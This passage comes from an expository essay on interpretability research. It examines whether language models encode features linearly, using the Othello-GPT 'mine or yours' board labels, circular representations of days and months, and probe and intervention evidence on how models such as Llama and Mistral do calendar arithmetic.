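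*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes the linear probes as "close to random". That is true only compared with the untrained network, since always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%.

To test whether the network uses the board information in its activations, Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers otherwise restore information about the original board. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

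Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Their evidence was good by the standards of the field. The edits worked, and the nonlinear probe did far better on the trained network than on the untrained one, a control that the most flexible alignment maps later failed. These checks show that training produced usable information about the board, but they don't show which variables the network stores.

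### Mine and yours

The idea for the new labels came from studying a single neuron. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, noticed that some neurons in Othello-GPT fired on every other move. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes one neuron in layer 5 that responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 when black was to move. When white was to move, it responded to the opposite colours. The rule is simpler if the discs are described by owner, because the neuron then responds in both cases when the opponent has D1 and the player to move has E2.

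Nanda trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Each was nearly perfect on its own player's turns, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly opposite.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then labelled every square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and trained a single linear probe on all turns. It reached 99% accuracy at layer 4 and peaked at 99.6% at layer 6. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe scored 62.2% before the first layer and between 74.4% and 75.0% after it. Li and colleagues' linear probes had done slightly better, at 77–80%. The survey by Lee and colleagues correctly reports the contrast as 62–75% against 99%, but lists seven layers for the network instead of the eight reported in both original papers.

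### Why the turn acts like XOR

Suppose an activation stores two numbers about a disc. The first, m, is 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, t, is 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is.

| To move | Owner of the disc | t | m | m × t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | 1 | −1 | −1 | White |
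| White | Mine | −1 | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | 1 | Black |

The colour depends on the product m × t. This is the XOR pattern again, so no weighted sum of m and t can recover the colour. But the colour is m on black's turns and −m on white's, which explains why Nanda's two probes pointed in opposite directions. That reversal also rules out simple crowding by addition, under which the weights would have kept the same sign.

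The example also roughly accounts for the failed probe's score. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones. A probe that did this perfectly and guessed the colour of every disc would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%, close to the scores reported in both papers.

Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe recovered the colours by combining the two linear features itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the broader worry that the probe, rather than the network, might have computed the whole board. This is unlikely, because a probe that could work out all the flips from a record of the moves should have had an error rate below 25% on the untrained network. The probe more plausibly computed only the last step, the product of m and t.

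### One vector for every position

A nonlinear code could explain why the linear probe failed and the nonlinear probe succeeded in Li and colleagues' experiments, but the "mine or yours" hypothesis explains both results too. It also predicts that adding a fixed vector for "mine" at a given square will turn an opponent's disc there into one's own. The same vector should therefore turn a white disc black when Black is to move and a black disc white when White is to move. A network that stored colour along a fixed direction would not respond this way.

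Nanda and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 positions, adding the vector at each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 they report for gradient descent through the nonlinear probe. Both kinds of edit worked, so a successful edit does not by itself decide between the two accounts. The linear result is more informative because the direction was the same for every position, whereas gradient descent could find a new change each time.

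Other parts of the network also fit the new labels. Some attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's moves. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. This edit was less precise, but it shows that the direction also affects the predicted moves.

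According to Nanda, before the new labels were known, Chris Olah had recorded a prediction that the nonlinear probe was doing a computation on top of a linear code. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, expected the code itself to be nonlinear. Olah's prediction was bold but hard to refute, because failing to find suitable labels would not have shown that none existed. Once Nanda had named the labels, the prediction could have failed on the next thousand positions, but it held. This makes the repair progressive by Lakatos's standard.

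Nanda and colleagues say their results do not contradict the earlier paper. Colour is still nonlinear in these activations, in the sense that no linear probe has read it well. The mistake was to infer that the model must encode the board nonlinearly, when this was true only of the board described by colour.

### Relabelling is also a rescue

A critic could fairly object that defenders of the linear hypothesis saved it with the same kind of move it was supposed to replace. The hypothesis predicted that a linear probe would distinguish black pieces from white. When that failed, its defenders changed the labels until a probe succeeded. A free choice of labels guarantees success, because one can draw any flat boundary through the activations and label its two sides "A" and "B". A free choice of features likewise guaranteed success for the 2022 version of the hypothesis.

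Nanda and colleagues concede part of this. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and write that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". As an example, they imagine a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects. One could equally call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity that Newton's law of gravity uses.

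Fixing the feature in advance, as Lee and colleagues demand, would stop a defender from presenting the new labels as a success for the old prediction. It would not help researchers choose which labels to try next, and "mine or yours" seems obvious only in hindsight, so that choice needs other limits.

### What limits the choice of labels

The Othello relabelling left very little room for adjustment. Whose turn it is determines how all 64 squares are relabelled in every game, and the rule has no parameters to fit to the activations. The relabelling also loses no information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert the new labels back into colours. An arbitrary boundary between "A" and "B" has neither property, and it gives no basis for predicting how the legal moves should change when an activation crosses it.

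New labels could still succeed just by making the task easier. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked this by training decoders on simple facts about each game instead of on the network's activations. The decoders received the move number and, for each square, which player had placed a disc there and how long ago, but they were not given the resulting flips. The best decoder scored 80% with the old labels and 81% with the new ones, so the relabelled task was hardly easier. The new labels raised the score of a linear probe on the activations from 74.5% to 98.6%.

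| Labels | Best decoder without flips | Linear probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74.5% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 81% | 98.6% |

The colour probe did worse than a decoder that never saw the network, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks flips. With the new labels, the probe closed 92% of the gap between the decoder's score and a perfect one. The new labels make the task about four points easier for a linear decoder, much less than the probe's gain of 24 points. This comparison is more useful than the untrained baseline in Nanda and colleagues' paper, where a linear probe scored only 34–37%, less than it would have scored by always answering "empty".

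Good labels should also work on networks other than the one they were derived from. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found linear board codes in Othello models of several sizes, generally stronger in later layers, and showed that editing them at certain layers changed the predicted moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that such codes appear even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Nanda also mentions that Haoxing Du had seen the same "mine or yours" pattern in networks that play Go, where black and white also take turns.

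Games in which a player has to pass would better show which variable the network tracks. A player with no legal move misses a turn, after which black no longer plays on the odd-numbered moves. Nanda and colleagues describe their labels in terms of odd and even moves, but after a single pass this rule and the rule "discs of the player to move" label every disc differently. A probe trained on games without passes could then match only one of the two rules.

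Even with the right labels, a successful probe does not show that a network's moves depend only on the board. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, and a network that relied only on the board would predict the same moves after each. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite Vafa and colleagues' finding that the Othello model trained on championship games fails this test, unlike the one trained on random games. They warn that the board can be decoded almost perfectly from a network that still relies on memorised patterns of moves. The network trained on random games may also use shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, it often determined the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. It still used the board, since edits late in the game reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

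The new labels may not be the most complete description of the code either. A standard linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that builds each direction from one vector for the square and one for the label. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the standard probe, and edits based on it left almost no errors. A version with more parameters reproduced the directions of the separately trained linear probes almost exactly.

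Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. Their account is still linear, unlike the nonlinear code of 2022, because the score for any one square and label is a weighted sum of the activation. This compact account is a stricter hypothesis than a list of 192 unrelated directions, because it would have failed if the squares had not shared structure.

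## Circles for days and months: the shape found in activations

In the Othello case, researchers kept the linear probe and changed the labels. The circles that some language models form for days and months are the best-known reason to look for more than one direction instead. Engels and colleagues found them by searching GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open language models, for features that need several directions at once, not by investigating a failed probe. The circles were the clearest examples of such features.

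### Searching a dictionary of vectors

The search starts from the dictionary of vectors that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. Training penalises both inaccuracy in the rewritten activations and the use of many vectors:

loss = (distance between activation and rewritten activation)² + λ × (number of vectors in use)

Two vectors are enough to span the plane of a circle, but the SAE would then need both for almost every point. It can reach a lower loss by learning many vectors spread around the circle and using only the nearest ones for each point. These vectors point in similar directions, so a circle should form a cluster in the dictionary. Engels and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two circles in separate planes, and clustering recovered both almost exactly.

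They then applied the method to layer 7 of GPT-2:

1. They sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them.
2. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's vectors alone, skipping any activation that used none of them.
3. They found the principal components of the rebuilt points, which are the directions along which the points vary most, and examined them two at a time.

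The days of the week lie in order around a circle in one cluster, as do the months in another and the years of the twentieth century in a third. The published plots use whichever pair of components shows the circle most clearly, usually the second and third. The first component tracks intensity and corresponds to the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone, which fits Olah's scaling condition.

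### When a plane holds one feature

Any two numbers can be plotted in a plane, so the researchers needed a rule for telling one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones. They call a feature f reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of places.
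- **Mixture:** in a share w of cases, b is zero and only a varies, while the remaining cases lie elsewhere. In symbols, p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), where δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0. A code with a separate direction for each breed of dog is a mixture, because only one breed is present at a time.

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores:

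S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The separability index, S, is the smallest mutual information between the two parts across all rotations. The mixture index, M, is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a straight line. The vector v and the number c set the line's direction and position. The band's width relative to the points' typical distance from the line is set by ε, which the researchers set to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

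For seven equally common points, evenly spaced on a circle, S is 1.95 bits, so even at the most favourable rotation, one coordinate gives a good deal of information about the other. M is 2/7, or 0.29, because a line can pass through at most two of the points. But read literally, the mixture condition makes this ring reducible, since two-sevenths of the cases lie exactly on one line. A ring with points all the way round would not have this problem. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines in natural text whether anything meaningful lies on the arcs between the days. Engels and colleagues concede that their scores measure a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

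### Few circles among thousands of clusters

To rank the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the researchers averaged each score over several planes and multiplied S by 1 − M. Days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. In a random ranking, all three would land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 times, so the scores do reflect something these clusters share.

The ranking is weaker as a method of discovery. The researchers had already picked out the three clusters by eye, after looking at about 500 of the 1,000, and eight other clusters ranked above the days. The order also depends on how the scores are combined. Combining each cluster's positions on the two separate lists instead put days 8th and years 12th but moved months to 105th.

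In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a similar procedure produced about 2,700 clusters, of which the researchers inspected about 2,000. They again found days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. They found no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features. They give several possible reasons: they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most such features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or few such features may exist.

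Leask, Bussmann and Nanda (2024), in *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, examined the same model with SAEs of different sizes. The smallest, with 768 vectors, had one vector for all weekdays. The largest, with 98,304, had seven vectors for single days and three that responded to every day. One can therefore describe the same activations as one circular feature or as seven directions arranged in a ring, depending partly on the size of the SAE. Their own clustering method recovered a group of calendar years but not the weekdays or months, and most of its clusters had no interpretable components.

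Given the results of these searches, a circle is a poor default explanation for a failed probe. Days and months are cyclic, so a circle is a natural guess for them. There is no similar reason to expect a circle for deception or for a word's grammatical role, and the searches found none.

### Which probes a circle would defeat

Suppose a layer stores the day of the week only as a point on a circle of radius 1, with the seven days spaced equally, about 51 degrees apart. A linear classifier can then identify every day. If it uses each day's coordinates as the weights for that day, each day's score is the cosine of the angle between that day and the stored day. The correct day scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.62, and the rest score less. The classifier errs only if noise brings a neighbour's score up to or above the correct day's.

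The gap narrows as the number of values grows. With twelve months the neighbours score 0.87, and with a hundred calendar years placed on one circle they would score 0.998. Noise on a circle with many values could therefore make a linear classifier unreliable, but its errors would be neighbouring values and its overall accuracy would stay well above chance.

The best linear regression on the number of the day, from Monday = 1 to Sunday = 7, gives these predictions:

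| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Prediction | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

The regression explains about 66% of the variance. Its largest errors are at Monday and Sunday, where the numbering jumps from 7 back to 1.

The claim that the feature is circular can be tested. If the circle explains the poor regression, the largest errors should fall on Monday and Sunday, the two ends of the week. Renumbering the days so that Thursday is 1 and Wednesday is 7 should move the largest errors to those two days. A regression that predicts the cosine and sine of the day's angle should also succeed. If the errors don't move, or if cosine and sine are just as hard to predict, the circle is the wrong explanation.

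A linear probe also fails on some yes/no questions about days arranged on a circle. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so it can separate Saturday and Sunday from the working days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. Of the 128 possible sets of days, including the empty set and the whole week, a line can pick out only 44.

All these failures assume that the probe sees nothing but the plane of the circle. Suppose the layer also stores a second circle in another plane, on which the days advance at twice the angle, and perhaps a third at three times the angle. The probe then has more to work with:

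| Circles | Dimensions | Variance of the day's number explained | Sets of days a linear probe can pick out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 66% | 44 of 128 |
| Two | 4 | 87% | 114 of 128 |
| Three | 6 | 100% | 128 of 128 |

The set of Monday, Wednesday and Friday is one of the 14 that still fail with two circles. The answer changes between yes and no six times from one Monday to the next, but a weighted sum over two circles can cross zero at most four times.

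Six dimensions are enough for a linear probe to give the seven days any scores, whatever shape their points form, as long as no flat five-dimensional subspace contains all seven points. The probe has six weights and a constant, so setting a score for each day gives seven equations in seven unknowns. Under that condition, the equations always have a solution.

A real activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a circle in two of them can explain why a probe with a single output predicts the number of the day poorly only if the other dimensions carry little reliable information about that number. The circle can't explain why a linear classifier scores near chance at identifying the day.

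In Prieto and colleagues' word-list network, for example, the month directions lay on a circle and no two were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98.

### Circles from word counts

The circles may owe more to the text than to anything the models do with it. Word-embedding models, such as word2vec, give each word one fixed vector, which they learn from how often words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months from these counts. They measure how much more often words i and j occur together than chance would predict:

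M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words within a short stretch of text, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. Training finds vectors whose dot products approximately match these values.

Suppose the value for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January and February are related as closely as November and December. Replacing every month with the next one then leaves all the dot products unchanged. This is possible only if a rotation of the space carries January's vector to February's, February's to March's, and December's back to January's. Points that such a rotation moves must travel around circles. The coordinates of month m, measured from the average of all the months, are therefore

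a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …

The first pair completes one cycle per year and the second completes two. The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on depend on how quickly the association between months fades with distance. In the fitted model they shrink from one pair to the next, so plots of the two largest components show a single circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B.

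They also tried to destroy the circle by setting every co-occurrence between two months to chance level. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings, excluding "May", which is also a verb. The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so a month's place in the year can be recovered from the other words near it. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, whereas number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

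The account has since predicted details that the original circle plots did not show. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, looked for the second circle of months in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 on the second; the theory predicts 30 and 60. Across all four dimensions, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month names.

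They then examined other researchers' finding that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the night sky. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the activations should also contain finer patterns, the counterpart of the second circle, called spherical harmonics of higher degree. Five of the seven models had these patterns in the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2, the next pattern after the sphere matched the prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems concern word embeddings, and that applying them to a language model's activations depends on an empirical assumption. They also expect many families of words to have no such symmetry.

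This theory of where the shapes come from is progressive by Lakatos's standard, because it predicted structure that nobody had reported, and some of that structure was then found. But it is about text statistics and does not show whether a model calculates with the circle.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose that the cosine similarity between two nearby representations reflects how close the concepts are, an approach that does not start from word counts. Under this assumption, they prove that distances along the curve of activations match distances between the concepts, up to a change of scale. They also plot the Mistral 7B months and days in three dimensions. The points rise and fall along the third dimension, which the two-dimensional plots did not show. A second circle would produce this kind of ripple.

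In GPT-2, activations for the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order, but distances along the curve did not match the number of years between dates, because recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then measured each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation between the two sets of distances rose to 0.99. They chose the new scale after seeing the old one fail, so the good fit to the same data is modest evidence for it. The new scale can be tested on other models, however. A model released in 2024 should place the years just before 2024 farther apart, and its curve should fit worse if the formula still uses 2019.

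### The same circle from two causes

A circle can also arise because a task requires one. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like hours on a clock. The network developed sine and cosine coordinates even though no two numbers in its training data were correlated, so word-count effects could not have produced the circle. Accuracy was 94% when the researchers kept only those coordinates and 3% when they removed only those coordinates.

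When the researchers widened the layer in their word-list network, the months spread out towards perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals stayed in order. The circle had been a compact way to fit twelve correlated words into limited space. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches how often the features occur together. For months in a language model, this check can't show whether the model also uses the circle for computation, because the text statistics would produce a circle either way.

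GPT-2's circles for days and months are among the clearest on record, but the model can't calculate with them. When Engels and colleagues asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is", GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Random guessing among the days or months would average 7 and 12. The circles might help GPT-2 predict which words appear near "Tuesday", or they might be a by-product of the text that no later layer uses as an angle.

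The plots rule out that GPT-2 stored the days at equal steps along a line or kept all seven equally far from one another, because neither layout would have produced an ordered ring in the rebuilt activations. But word embeddings contain the same circle of months and perform no calendar arithmetic, so we should expect a circle whether or not a model calculates with it. Seeing one should therefore hardly change the odds that the model does. Lee and colleagues list the day and month circles as counterexamples to the strong LRH, but that conclusion has to rest on interventions in models that can do the arithmetic.

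## Whether models do calendar arithmetic on the circle

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answer enough calendar questions correctly for researchers to test whether they use the circle. A model that did could work out "two days from Monday" by turning Monday's point two steps, about 103 degrees, to land on Wednesday. Small networks trained only on modular addition can work this way, by combining the cosine and sine of each number's angle with the identity

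cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and the matching one for sine. Researchers call this the clock algorithm.

Engels and colleagues argued that the day and month circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" when language models answer calendar arithmetic questions. This is a much stronger claim than that the circles exist, because word counts alone give no reason to expect that moving a month's point would change a model's answer.

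### Moving the starting day

The test used the same 49 weekday and 144 month questions on which GPT-2 had scored at about chance. The questions pair every starting day or month with every interval of up to a full cycle. When only days or months counted as possible answers, Mistral 7B got 31 weekday questions and 125 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Both models had only trivial accuracy on purely numerical versions such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

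Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation at the word for the starting day or month:

1. They reduced the activations to their five largest principal components, to limit overfitting.
2. They fitted a linear map, which they call a circular probe, from those five numbers to each day's ideal position on a circle. For day k, this is (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).
3. To turn Monday into Thursday, they set the activation's position on the circle to Thursday's ideal point and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the questions.

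Averaging the rest removes any other trace of Monday at that word, so the later layers can use only two numbers to identify the day. Thursday's point comes from the formula rather than from a run on a Thursday question, so it carries no other information about Thursday.

They did this for every question and every alternative starting point, 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months. They then compared the old and new answers by their logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. In the early layers, moving the point had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from the other question. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new weekday answer's logit was on average 2.58 higher than the old one's, making the new answer about 13 times as likely. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

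Moving the point also usually worked better than swapping all five principal components. This comparison is biased toward the circle, because the swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, including anything else that identified the original day.

A second version used the plane that the SAE search had found in Mistral, and used the calendar questions only to position the circle within that plane. At layer 8, the new answer led by 2.01, slightly less than before. The same plane also worked at layer 6, where the new answer led by 2.32, whereas the five-component probe from layer 8 left the old and new answers about even at that layer.

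Engels and colleagues also tested points that don't correspond to any day. They swept over 100 angles and over distances from zero to twice the normal radius, and recorded Mistral's top answer at each point. They concluded that Mistral reads the day from the angle, as Olah's scaling condition requires. On their conference slides, they summarized the experiments as showing that the circle is causal.

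### Would any seven points pass?

A successful swap shows that the later layers can identify the starting day from the circle, but not how they use it to compute the answer. They could rotate Thursday's point two steps around the circle, or they could look up Thursday as day 4, add 2, and convert 6 back to Saturday. Both methods would change the answer to "Saturday" when the experimenter moves the starting point from Monday to Thursday. The lookup needs only seven recognisable points, and *Spokes, not a Ring* reports that weekday activations behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

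The swap does not show that the circular order matters either. Suppose a model gave each day its own unit, in no order at all. A linear map could still send the seven units to seven points on a circle. If we ignore the cut to five components, averaging out everything else and writing Monday's point back would leave the units at these values:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
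| 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

A later layer that selects the day with the strongest unit would still select Monday. A code without a circle can therefore pass the test, though with a much smaller margin than the usual 1 against 0.

To separate the two codes, researchers could fit the probe to a circle with the days in a scrambled order and repeat the swaps. The scrambled circle would work as well as the correct one if each day had its own unit, but the swaps should fail if the model stored only a true circle, because no linear map could scramble it. Engels and colleagues report no such control, and with five components it would be a weak test for weekdays. If all five distinguished the days, a linear map could fit, on average, 5/6 of the variance of a randomly scrambled week. The share is 5/11 for twelve months and 2/6 for a week in a two-dimensional plane. The result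 with the SAE plane is better evidence for the circle because a two-dimensional fit has little freedom to impose an order that isn't there.

Some of Mistral's mistakes are also unexpected if it adds days by rotating points on a circle. Adding seven days is a full turn, so the answer should be the starting day. Mistral got all seven of these questions wrong, answering "Sunday" to four of them. However, it got 11 of the 12 questions about adding twelve months right, so the fault may lie in how it handles the word "seven".

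### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the scrambled-order control for numbers. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each T is the period of a circle. Positions on the circle with period 10 repeat every ten numbers, so they give the last digit, and the circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix.

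In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, researchers replaced the activation for one of the two numbers in a sum with the fitted helix for another number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the answer to the new sum by 7.21. Substituting the other number's whole activation raised it by 8.34, using nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the result depends on the order of the numbers and not just on having nine adjustable vectors.

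Circles may help because adding along a line requires great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, yet adding positions on that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Over 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, as we would expect if the model represents the last digit more reliably than the rest of the number.

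They propose that GPT-J adds by the clock algorithm on these circles, although they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the answer had a weaker effect at the final token, and they suspect this model also uses other methods.

Other researchers have found similar codes. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that moving a digit five steps around its circle often changes the number as intended. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periods of 2, 5 and 10 in many models, but adds that a strong periodic signal does not guarantee a probe can read a number's remainder. None of these periods is 7 or 12, so a model that used them for calendar questions would have to treat days and months as ordinary numbers.

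### Six months after August is fourteen

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B treats months this way. They tested it on ordinary sums and on questions about months, weekdays and hours of the day, with intervals of up to two full cycles. It got 97% of the sums right. For intervals of up to one cycle, it answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly. With the longer intervals included, these three scores fell to between 65% and 71%.

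They first used DAS to find where the final token's activation holds the starting month, the interval and the answer. The crucial step was in layer 18's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activation separately. Just before this MLP, swapping one eight-dimensional subspace changed the starting month as predicted in 93% of test pairs, and swapping another changed the interval in 97.5%. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping a subspace for the answer worked in 85% of pairs. Weekdays and hours followed the same pattern. The model therefore seems to combine its two inputs in the layer-18 MLP.

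If the model combined them by rotating a month's point around a circle, that circle should be present at that layer. Using circular probes like those of Engels and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues recovered the circle at the word for the starting day or month across the layers, but could not reliably find one for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

This evidence is itself a failed linear probe, and the probe was given only five principal components, so it may have missed a circle. Engels and colleagues had the same problem in Mistral, where the largest components at the final token showed no obvious circle for the answer. After they subtracted everything that the starting day and the interval explained separately, a very clear circle appeared at layer 25. A circle at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B could be hidden in the same way.

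Feucht and colleagues went beyond the failed probe and proposed that the model stores a different variable at layer 18, the ordinary sum of the interval and the month's number. For "six months after August", this would be 6 + 8 = 14. If so, the part of the activation that stores the sum should be interchangeable with the same part from the prompt "6+8=". Copying it from the addition prompt into any month question should produce "February", the second month, and copying it from the August question into an addition prompt should produce "14".

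Both predictions largely held. Copying from sums into calendar questions gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, it did so about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. Copying from month questions into sums never produced a month, and it gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114.

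The transfers also distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September. The two numbers would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, so this result is direct evidence against the model adding on that circle. Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, the transfer exposed the correct sum 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model had reached 30 but failed to convert it to June.

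Trouble with conversion would explain why Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when the count passed December. On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other. This gap is weaker evidence than the transfers because it does not appear in every model. With intervals of up to a year, 78 of the 144 month questions pass December. Llama-3.1-8B answered about two-thirds of those correctly, while Llama 3 8B answered 77 correctly with the wording that Engels and colleagues used.

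The weekday results are less clean. For months, Feucht and colleagues could fix the numbering in advance, with January as 1. For weekdays, they chose numberings that fitted the results. They counted Monday as 5 because the transfers into sums came out four higher than expected, but in a later experiment they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call the matter "messy". One constant still had to fit every weekday question, but the months are the stricter test.

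### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues then searched the layer-18 MLP for the neurons that do the adding. They selected the 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the total) whose outputs lie most strongly in the subspace for the answers to ordinary sums. The table gives the model's accuracy after they set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. The calendar rows cover intervals of up to one cycle.

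| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | All others off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The neurons fall into groups whose activity rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Each group writes to a circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods 5 and 20 both point to 2, as they should for a sum of 22. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons mostly multiply a signal from the starting hour by a signal from the interval. The clock algorithm needs such products, though Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons follow its formula exactly.

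Llama-3.1-8B therefore does add with circles, but they are the circles for numbers and not the ones for months or weekdays.

To test whether the model relies on the number circles, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on sums alone to predict the circles' cosines and sines, then used the probes' directions to steer the calendar answers. For example, changing the stored sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change "July" to "June". On average the answers changed as intended, but the researchers had to place the new points ten times as far from the centre as the original ones. Results also varied between questions. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".

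Feucht and colleagues take the need for a large factor as a sign that these features alone may not fully override later computation. The large factor also pushes the activation far outside its normal range, where a model may respond unusually. The transfers between tasks avoid this problem because they copy values from real runs. They are therefore better evidence that the model stores a sum.

### The circle as input

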